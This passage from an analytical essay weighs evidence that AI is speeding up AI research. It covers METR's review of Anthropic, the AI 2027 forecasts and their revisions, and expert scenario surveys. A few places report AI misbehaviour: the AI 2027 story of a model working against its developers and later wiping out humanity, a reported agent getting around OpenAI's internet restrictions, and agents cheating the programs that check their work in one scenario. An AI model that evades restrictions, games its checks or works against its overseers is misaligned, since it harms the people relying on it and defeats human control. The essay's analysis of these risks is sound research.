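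"Twice as fast as before" is therefore a different claim from "twice as fast as without AI". Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). A speed-up of 1.7 or 1.8 in October is compatible with that statement.

METR still criticised Anthropic's assessment of the danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the main assessment, METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whose work on biological anchors Davidson used, went further after reading the November assessment. She thought Anthropic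 had already passed the point that its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

### Why METR ruled out faster growth in compute

More training compute could explain a doubled pace only if compute had started growing faster. If a company multiplies its compute by five every year, its capability rises steadily, because each fivefold increase adds about the same number of points to an index like the AECI. The old trend already includes that steady rise.

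As a rough calculation, suppose half of the old progress came from compute growing fivefold a year and half from better methods. If methods kept contributing the same amount, compute would have to contribute three times as much as before to double total progress. Each factor of five in compute adds the same amount of progress, so compute would have to grow 5 × 5 × 5, or 125-fold, a year.

An increase that large would be obvious in Anthropic's training records. METR had figures for compute in each area of training and says it is confident that faster scaling did not cause the acceleration. This is its firmest claim about causes, and it fits Epoch AI's industry-wide figures, which show no sudden rise in the growth of training compute.

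Even if compute didn't grow faster, better use of the same compute could explain the acceleration, such as spending more of it on reinforcement learning. Xataka mentions hiring as another possible cause. METR, which had headcount data, thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It believes AI's contribution has grown since then. The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and outsiders can't recalculate it because Anthropic redacted the breakdown of progress.

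### Surveys, lines of code and research that Claude leads

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than the benchmarks show. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure staff had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

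In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey on the use of the company's models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the framing was a problem. METR's previous research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

A claim about productivity can also mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets an earlier fourfold claim strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI assistance if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely and says that believing in it would radically shorten the author's timelines.

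Even a true twelvefold gain would not make progress 12 times as fast if experiments still had to wait for chips. In the earlier formula for labour and compute, with equal weights, 12 times the labour makes research only 1.85 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and about 3.5 times as fast if it is 1. METR's estimate of the AI-driven speed-up could therefore be right even if the staff were not exaggerating. But the polls can't confirm it, because the same answers fit a wide range of speed-ups.

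The amount of code engineers produce is a more objective measure, though it doesn't measure research directly. Anthropic reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024, but says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies a large productivity gain. If each line is as useful as before, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output.

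In a simple version of the calculation, output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1. Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If each new line is only half as useful as an old one, the multiple falls to 2, and if only a quarter as useful, to 1.4. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed quality of the new code. Kwa gives the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

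Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may come close to full automation by the end of that year. A share that starts near zero can rise steeply and then slow down as only the hardest tasks remain, so data from the early months can't show whether that forecast is right.

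In interviews with METR, Anthropic employees said that AI currently speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by making fully autonomous contributions. METR also saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

### Did Anthropic catch up or pull ahead?

METR lists three reasons why its estimate might be too high. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. The AECI focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. And Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If its normal pace was a third higher than that, the 1.9 figure falls to about 1.4.

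nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of brief posts that the pseudonymous LessWrong writer began in 2024, develops the point about the earlier pace into a rival explanation. When the best ECI scores began to rise faster in 2024, the change came from OpenAI, which had the first reasoning models. Anthropic's own scores show no such change that year. They began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, and the post finds this even in the ordinary ECI, without any unreleased models.

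Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, but at a different time. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. If coding agents had also doubled the pace, the industry's best models should now be improving about four times as fast on the ECI as they did before 2024, but they aren't.

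This account is simple and explains why Anthropic's old pace looks slow compared with its new one. It would also explain why the measured acceleration is smaller when the analysis includes other developers, since some of them had sped up before the comparison with 2025 begins. METR partly agrees, because it thinks other causes played a large role at first. The two accounts differ on what has kept the pace high since.

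Suppose Anthropic's pace has stayed at exactly double since late 2025, as a straight line after the bend would suggest. If AI caused 30% of the extra progress at first and causes 80% now, the share from everything else must have fallen from 70% to 20%. The gains from reinforcement learning could have faded as AI became more useful, but it would be a coincidence if the two changes canceled out. If the pace has instead kept rising, AI's contribution could have grown without an offsetting decline elsewhere. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have increased further, but there is too little public evidence to tell whether the trend is a straight line or a curve.

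Figures from OpenAI point to a second acceleration there, on a different measure. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss, which OpenAI reports as log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Each model was tested on the same text, taken from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

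The ratio is high partly because there was little progress before. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. In those years OpenAI made most of its gains in the later stages of training, so when it returned to improving pretraining, almost any success would have looked like a sharp acceleration. If OpenAI had kept improving pretraining by 0.08 a year, the same recent pace would be only a doubling.

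Some of the change may also come from the measurement. The test text is a small sample, as OpenAI admits, and Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact. thezvi thinks this is possible but unlikely, and takes the data as further evidence that progress is accelerating. The data at least weaken the argument that nothing new has happened at OpenAI since 2024, but they don't show that AI caused the change, because a decision to put more effort into pretraining could produce the same curve.

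Anthropic answered with its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it can't be used to test nostalgebraist's explanation.

### Diminishing returns and the cost of progress

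METR saw no evidence that a shortage of better algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. It also saw no strong diminishing returns, and concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, so it has little confidence in this part of the assessment. Anthropic redacted the reasoning, so readers can't check it.

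Sceptics think progress is becoming harder in ways the aggregate figures don't show. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam argues that returns are diminishing, and interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If AI's ability to do such work has stopped improving, higher benchmark scores won't make it a much better researcher, and the feedback required for an intelligence explosion will be weak.

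METR's finding is evidence against the strongest version of Naam's view on diminishing returns. If ideas at Anthropic had become so hard to find that extra effort achieved almost nothing, its pace of progress could not easily have doubled. But progress can accelerate for a long time while ideas steadily become harder to find, as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty. If each unit of progress takes 50% more work than it did a year ago, and people and AI together do three times as much work, progress is twice as fast. If the amount of work then stopped growing while the difficulty kept rising at the same rate, the pace would fall below its original level within two years.

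METR's finding is less informative about real research tasks. Its estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and its broadest published evidence comes from an index of tasks that are easy to check. AI could improve quickly on those tasks while making little progress at choosing which experiments to run or working out why a large training run went wrong. It can still help by speeding up coding, which gives researchers more time for such judgements, but the work that still needs people limits the speed-up.

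Flat results on one company's test may reflect the test more than the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated publicly available models for METR and found that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The rapid improvement is evidence against a general standstill, but the difficulty of measurement may make disagreements about tasks near the limit of what AI can do harder to resolve.

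The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas raise a different objection. They argue that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last, so a company can go faster only by spending disproportionately more. If a company's pace doubled while its annual research budget grew fivefold, each unit of progress would cost 2.5 times as much. Doubling the pace again would take another fivefold increase, bringing the budget to 25 times the original. Eventually customers or investors would refuse to pay.

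METR's estimate doesn't contradict this, because it measures how fast Anthropic progresses, not how much that progress costs. METR did see how much the company spends on running AI agents, which is money it could spend on other things, such as experiments. AI could cause most of the acceleration and still be an expensive way to accelerate. Cost matters less for now at Anthropic, where revenue in the third quarter of 2026 covered nearly all expenses. It would matter a great deal if revenue growth slowed while each further improvement became more expensive.

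Rising costs also don't rule out a software loop in principle, because better software makes AI research cheaper. This fully offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas exactly when r is above 1.

### A faster pace and a self-sustaining one

AI can speed up research without starting an intelligence explosion. If today's AI makes research 1.8 times as fast and later models are no more helpful, the pace rises once and then holds steady, or declines as ideas become harder to find.

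If each year's progress makes further progress 20% harder, and the resulting models make researchers 10% more productive, a pace of 1.8 would fall to 1.8 × 1.1/1.2, or 1.65, after a year. If the models instead made researchers 30% more productive, the pace would rise to 1.95. METR could have measured 1.8 in either case.

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for both situations. In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham observe that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to its own development, while others require faster-than-exponential growth or development without people. What METR found at Anthropic meets the loosest definition but not the strictest, since researchers there still use AI mainly as an assistant. Whitfill and Cunningham avoid the term and instead ask how strong the feedback is and whether it could sustain an acceleration by itself.

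*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* represents AI progress as a diagram of quantities joined by arrows. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the second quantity rises when the first rises by 1%. Whether AI capabilities accelerate depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop of arrows.

A loop with three steps illustrates this. Better AI increases the amount of research, more research improves the algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. Suppose the elasticities of these steps are 0.5, 1.2 and 1. If AI becomes 10% more capable, the amount of research rises by 5%, the algorithms improve by 6%, and AI becomes another 6% more capable. The product of the elasticities is 0.5 × 1.2 × 1 = 0.6, so each trip around the loop produces a gain 60% as large as the one before. The next gains are 3.6% and about 2.2%, and they continue to shrink toward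 zero, so the initial 10% gain grows to a total of about 25%.

If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the first elasticity rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the product becomes 1.08, and the same initial gain of 10% is followed by gains of 10.8% and 11.7%. The loop is now self-sustaining, although only one of its three parts has changed. A loop can also get much stronger without becoming self-sustaining. At an elasticity of 0.7, the product is 0.84, and an initial gain of 10% grows to a total of more than 60% before the successive gains die out. To the people involved, this might feel much like the beginning of an explosion.

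Using existing data, the paper roughly calculates that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. Whitfill and Cunningham call their choice of numbers very loose and a first draft. They are least sure how much a more capable AI increases the rate of algorithmic progress. An error in that estimate directly affects the result, because the model multiplies all the elasticities together.

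The calculation dates from September, before METR published its assessment, which bears on that uncertain link. A 1.7- or 1.8-fold speed-up from AI suggests that the link is already substantial, but estimating the missing elasticity also requires knowing how much more capable the AI had become over the same period, in the model's units, and how much of the extra speed came from Anthropic running more AI on more chips. If Anthropic gave its researchers ten times as much AI assistance and progress sped up by 80%, part of the gain would disappear in a software-only loop, where the stock of chips is fixed.

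Repeated measurements would be more informative than any single one. If AI's contribution keeps growing while headcount and compute grow no faster than before, the feedback loop is getting stronger. If Anthropic's pace stays at about double, the change in late 2025 will look more like OpenAI's in 2024.

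## AI 2027 and its revisions

METR's estimate changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, which had already published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of AI taking over its own development, in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, led the project, and Scott Alexander helped with the writing. In the story, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at programming to speed up research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. AI passes human level in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence around the end of it. China steals the leading model and stays close behind, which makes both China and the United States reluctant to slow down.

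Most of the authors expected the real transition to come later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that a slower transition had about an 80% chance. Any particular detail was even less likely. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland recalled that they had given perhaps a 10 or 20% chance to the specific goals that the story's AI develops. The dates, however, rest on calculations that readers can check and change.

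### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts its calculation in March 2027 with a superhuman coder. A company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 copies of this system for each of its human researchers, and each copy would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which meets the same standard in all of AI research, including choosing experiments.

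A superintelligent AI researcher is a more advanced milestone. Measured in doublings, its lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. If the best researcher is four times as good as the median (two doublings), this AI is 16 times as good as the best (four doublings). The last milestone, artificial superintelligence, has a similar lead over the best professionals in every kind of mental work.

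For each interval, the authors estimated how long people would need to cross it without AI's help or extra chips. They then estimated how much AI would speed up software progress at the start and end of the interval.

Take the interval from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher. The authors gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, their median was four years of human work. At a constant speed-up of 5, that work would take almost ten months, and at 25 it would take two. But the speed-up grows as the work proceeds, from 5 at the start to about 11 at the halfway point and 25 at the end. The first two years of work therefore take 3.3 months and the other two take 1.5 months, for a total of 4.8. The general formula is

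calendar time = H × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a),

where H is the human-only time and a and b are the speed-ups at the start and end. Allowing for the 15% chance that there is no gap to cross lowers the median to about four months, which gives a date of July 2027. The table applies the formula to all three intervals.

| Interval | Human-only time | Speed-up | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
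| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

In the forecast, AI does 118 years of human research in about ten months, mostly because the speed-up keeps rising. If the speed-up stopped rising at 25 times, the same work would take five years, and if it stayed at 5 times, almost 24 years. The authors were very unsure of their inputs. Their 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100, even assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027.

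### Where the speed-ups and the years come from

The speed-up of 5 was originally based on guesses by Kokotajlo and Lifland. They assumed that a superhuman coder would write code about 100 times as fast, but that researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for them to run. They estimated how much a company could gain by giving all its chips to one team at a time, running smaller experiments and catching bugs earlier. They multiplied these gains to get 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

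The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. The authors thought this was too high and used other methods, which relied on small, informal surveys. In one, they reasoned that researchers working 30 times as fast would have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own time and be about 22% as productive per hour, so progress would be about seven times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers would multiply this by 3, and making all of them as good as the best would multiply it by another 2.5. They would lose about half the gain because so many would be copies of the same mind, which leaves 26. Rejecting 417 was reasonable, but it also casts doubt on the estimate of 5, which came from the same method.

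The 19 years in the second row come from an assumption about diminishing returns. The authors counted about ten years of research behind an AI as good as OpenBrain's median researcher and guessed that matching the best researcher would take five more, which multiplies total effort by 1.5. The next gap is twice as large, so it takes two more factors of 1.5. That brings the total to 15 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 34 years, 19 more than before. If matching the best researcher took ten years instead of five, each factor would be 2 and the next gap would take 60 years of research. Its calendar time would then rise from under four months to eleven.

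These numbers imply an r of about 4, well above the range of 0.5 to 2 that Eth and Davidson gave for a fixed stock of chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the usual estimates miss much of the benefit of new methods, because they measure how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old result. The old algorithm may be unable to match some new results with any amount of compute. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. This is a good reason to expect r to be higher than the measurements suggest, but it gives no way to tell how much higher.

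They also answer the objection that tasks AI can't speed up must limit the whole process. If AI chose experiments that were three times as informative, progress would triple even if each experiment took as long as before. Their main evidence for how much these choices could improve is their survey of eight researchers, whose median answer was that the best people at their companies choose experiments about three times as well as the typical ones. How far the pattern continues above the human range is a guess.

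Professional forecasters the authors consulted expected a slower transition. They put the first interval at about seven months instead of four, and the second at a year.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced this calculation with a simulation, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The simulation tracks the leading company's effective compute. As this rises, AI can do more of the company's coding and gets better research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Coding labour, research taste and the compute available for experiments set the pace of software progress, which raises effective compute further, though new ideas also get harder to find.

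The milestones are now points along a continuous curve, and the simulation calculates the speed-up at each one, which was previously assigned in advance. The first milestone is the automated coder, an AI system good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The estimate of how much effective compute this takes comes from extending METR's time-horizon trend and guessing what horizon such a system would have.

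Once AI does all the coding, further improvements in coding help less and less, because the company is short of compute for experiments. Progress then depends mainly on AI's research taste. In the fastest runs, taste improves more quickly than ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of capability takes less time than the last even if nothing else improves. AI can then go from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months. In the slowest runs, taste improves too slowly to keep up, and the acceleration dies out until the company gets more chips. The time AI takes to get from fully automated coding to superhuman researcher depends on how good its taste already is at the start, and on how much the shortage of compute limits the benefit of faster coding.

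With Lifland's settings, 26% of the runs went from automated coder to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years. He used his judgement to raise the three-year figure to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production. In August 2026 the authors added a simulation of the training runs needed to turn better algorithms into better AI, which slowed the modelled transition somewhat.

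*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mentions preliminary results on research taste from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts. The test used tasks with answers that can be checked, so the results may be weak evidence of how well the model would choose a research direction whose value becomes clear only a year later.

The new model's forecast for the full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old model's. The change came mostly from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and little from new evidence about the world.

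### Three revisions towards earlier dates

By the time of the December revision, the group had begun to compare the scenario with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. By mid-2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, was 74.5%, against a predicted 85%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

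The average depends on how the predictions are combined. Counting each prediction separately, instead of averaging by category, gave a mean of 75%. The average also mixes causes with symptoms. How much AI speeds up AI research matters most for the length of the transition, and this speedup was behind schedule, mainly because the authors now thought they had overestimated it at the start.

After that, their forecasts moved earlier. The table shows their median dates for the automated coder.

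| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, citing new measurements from METR. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast date for an automated coder forward by about six months.

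In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they trust most, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2 and expected the amount above 1 to double every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

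Starting from an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 delays the automated coder by almost a year. METR had measured uplifts of between 1.04 and 1.2 in an experiment, though it thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The three methods gave similar dates in the full model, which the authors found encouraging. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but accepted that they might have been biased towards what they already believed.

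The largest revision came on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted METR's findings at Anthropic into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the original scenario. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They now defined this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

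The speed-up of 1.7 applies to all progress, including the part that comes from more training compute. If compute and software each provide half of normal progress and AI speeds up only software, then software must be improving 2.4 times as fast as it would without AI. In the April 2025 forecast, a superhuman coder would make software improve 5 times as fast.

### Reliance on one redacted report

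The authors call METR's report the biggest reason they changed their view. In August they had judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Three months later they judged that events were ahead of the scenario on the most important measure. Both judgements could be right, since benchmark scores and revenue can lag behind an increase in research speed. But outsiders can't check the newer claim, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence for it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic complaining that the report "is missing too much". METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

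Some of the November forecasts came from extrapolation instead of the model. Extending the recent trend in research taste put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated put it in late 2027, and extending what its staff say about their own productivity put it in mid-2028. These dates agree fairly well, but they all depend on information from one company.

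The authors also looked at only the simulated runs in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of runs had reached that speed-up. When a model gives such low odds to what seems to have happened, the model or the measurement may be wrong. Keeping only the matching runs assumes that both are right and that the world is an unusual case. The resulting date was later when the authors also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. They looked for mistakes in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

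The blogger Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were treating this possibility as the baseline. He also thought that anyone who changed their mind sharply because of METR should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. That reasoning relies less on METR and more on what the companies say about themselves.

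### Time horizons and curves that reach infinity

An older criticism concerns when the story's explosion begins. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave substantial weight to the possibility that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so an AI would reach an unlimited horizon in under four years whether it started out able to manage only one-second tasks or hour-long ones. The pseudonymous blogger titotal objected that such a strong assumption leaves the data with little influence on the forecast.

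The authors defend the shape of the curve by arguing that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, at which point its horizon will be infinite. That is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or how sharp it will be. They also drew one of the original curves incorrectly. By early 2026, METR's 80% horizon had grown at 66% of the pace predicted by that curve, but at 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of the actual model.

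AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that the project never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". This is fair as long as readers treat the model's output as organised judgement. In August 2026 the project moved some way towards its critics' position by giving coding uplift more weight than time horizons, partly because a faster-than-exponential curve makes less difference to coding uplift.

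In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the time horizons themselves. Using figures the companies have published about their own work, he estimates that AI completes real tasks with 80% reliability only up to about 16 minutes in length at OpenAI and nine at Google. By that standard, the original AI 2027 curve was more than 100 times too high. Part of the gap was foreseeable, because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who already knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges that AI 2027 had warned of such a gap.

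A constant hundredfold gap would set the forecast back by only a little over two years, since it amounts to between six and seven doublings at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the scenario or METR's trend implied. If that continues, adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecast. But AI can speed up research a great deal by doing thousands of short tasks, so uplift could still grow quickly while the horizon grows slowly. The horizon would have to catch up before AI could run long projects by itself.

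### Slowing down on purpose

Every date in these forecasts is conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, which the authors made explicit in August 2026. AI 2027 presents going that fast as a choice. Late in 2027 in the story, researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest model is working against them, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it.

In one ending, the committee continues development because China is only months behind. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and later wipes out humanity to make room for its own infrastructure, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* recounts. In the other, the company isolates the model and builds its successors from an older design whose reasoning people can read. The company still reaches superintelligence in 2028, only a few months later, but uses the delay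 to change the kind of AI it builds.

The timing and form of restraint affect how much it lengthens the transition. A six-month pause before the superhuman coder exists delays the ten-month transition by six months without lengthening it. The transition may get shorter if companies keep buying chips during the pause. Limiting how much AI can contribute to AI research does lengthen the transition. In the April 2025 calculation, halving the speed-up at every stage doubles the transition to about 21 months, and holding the speed-up at 5 extends it to more than two decades. The August 2026 version of the model can also estimate the effect of policies that limit developers' compute.

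The more AI speeds up research, the more progress a company loses by pausing. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast, a company that stops for two weeks loses a little over three weeks of progress at the unaided pace. If AI makes it 25 times as fast, the company loses almost a year, and a rival that keeps going gains that much ground. This is one reason the authors want an agreement that covers everyone. In November 2026 they called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement of the kind they had proposed earlier that year in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

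Real pauses so far have been short and voluntary. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, it paused other training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Zvi notes in *AI #196* that the company had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November. These pauses show that a leading developer will stop for a while when its own safeguards fail, but they are weak evidence that it would stop long enough to change the length of the transition, or that its competitors would wait.

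A longer slowdown would need a way to check that everyone was keeping to it. OpenAI has proposed using pretraining loss to set the pace. But a company could hold its pretraining loss steady and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

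## Scenario sets that include slow paths

AI 2027 follows one path in detail. Other groups describe several, including slow ones. Some ask experts how likely each path is, and others give no odds.

### Slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began a three-year survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It collects forecasts from more than 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records on other forecasting questions) and 1,400 members of the public. One early question described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030.

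In the slow scenario of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The moderate scenario lies between the two.

The average expert on FRI's panel expected 23% of the panel to pick the rapid scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality and 28% to pick the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. FRI first reported these figures as the chances of each scenario, but the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) quotes the question, which asked for percentages of the panel. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports the 23% figure more accurately, as the share of the panel expected to choose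 the rapid scenario.

Two experts can both answer 23% and mean quite different things. One might see a 30% chance of rapid progress, and expect 70% of the panel to pick the rapid scenario if it happens and 3% if it doesn't, which averages out at 23%. The other might be certain that progress will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will interpret it as rapid, which leaves no chance of a future that most of the panel would call rapid.

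Panellists choose the scenario that fits best, so the rapid scenario also covers anything faster, including superintelligence in 2027, and the slow scenario also covers a complete standstill. The survey's designers say they didn't intend the question to capture extreme outcomes, so the results are little help in estimating the chance of a very fast transition.

The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between people and the other half to each person's own uncertainty. Nearly all the forecasts were for far less progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting.

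A later wave of the survey asked panellists when they expected the rapid scenario to arrive (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, 2026). A date is easier to interpret than a share of the panel, but the two can't be compared directly, so the new answers don't show whether the experts have become more confident in rapid progress. The panel answered months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

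### The OECD's four paths

In *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD calls all four plausible, but that word could describe a 5% chance or a 50% chance.

The paper defines its scenarios by what AI can do in 2030, using capability indicators that the OECD is still testing. It discusses the inputs to AI progress separately, as a source of uncertainty. A rough calculation shows what kinds of assumption could separate the four paths. The growth rates in the table come from Epoch AI's estimates for compute and the low estimate for algorithmic progress (threefold a year), not from the OECD.

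| Path | Assumptions | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | Spending stays flat, algorithms stop improving, chips still get cheaper | 1.5 times | 5 times |
| Slower | Spending stays flat, algorithms improve at the old rate | 4.5 times | 410 times |
| Continued | Spending and algorithms both keep their recent pace | 15 times | 51,000 times |
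| Accelerating | As above, but AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress (ninefold a year) | 45 times | 4.1 million times |

If each tenfold increase in effective compute raises capability by the same amount, the continued path brings nearly seven times as much progress as the stalled one. The accelerating path brings only 1.4 times as much as the continued one, because in that scenario AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, and only once. A self-sustaining software loop would bring much more progress.

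Progress can also stall while the inputs keep growing, if extra compute stops making models more capable. In 2030 this would look the same as a stall that began when investors lost interest, but what followed would differ. Investors can come back within a year, while a limit in the method lasts until somebody finds a new method. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, combines both causes in its "Plateau" scenario, in which developers run short of data, AI agents learn to cheat the programs that check their work, and American investment stalls.

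### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for decades

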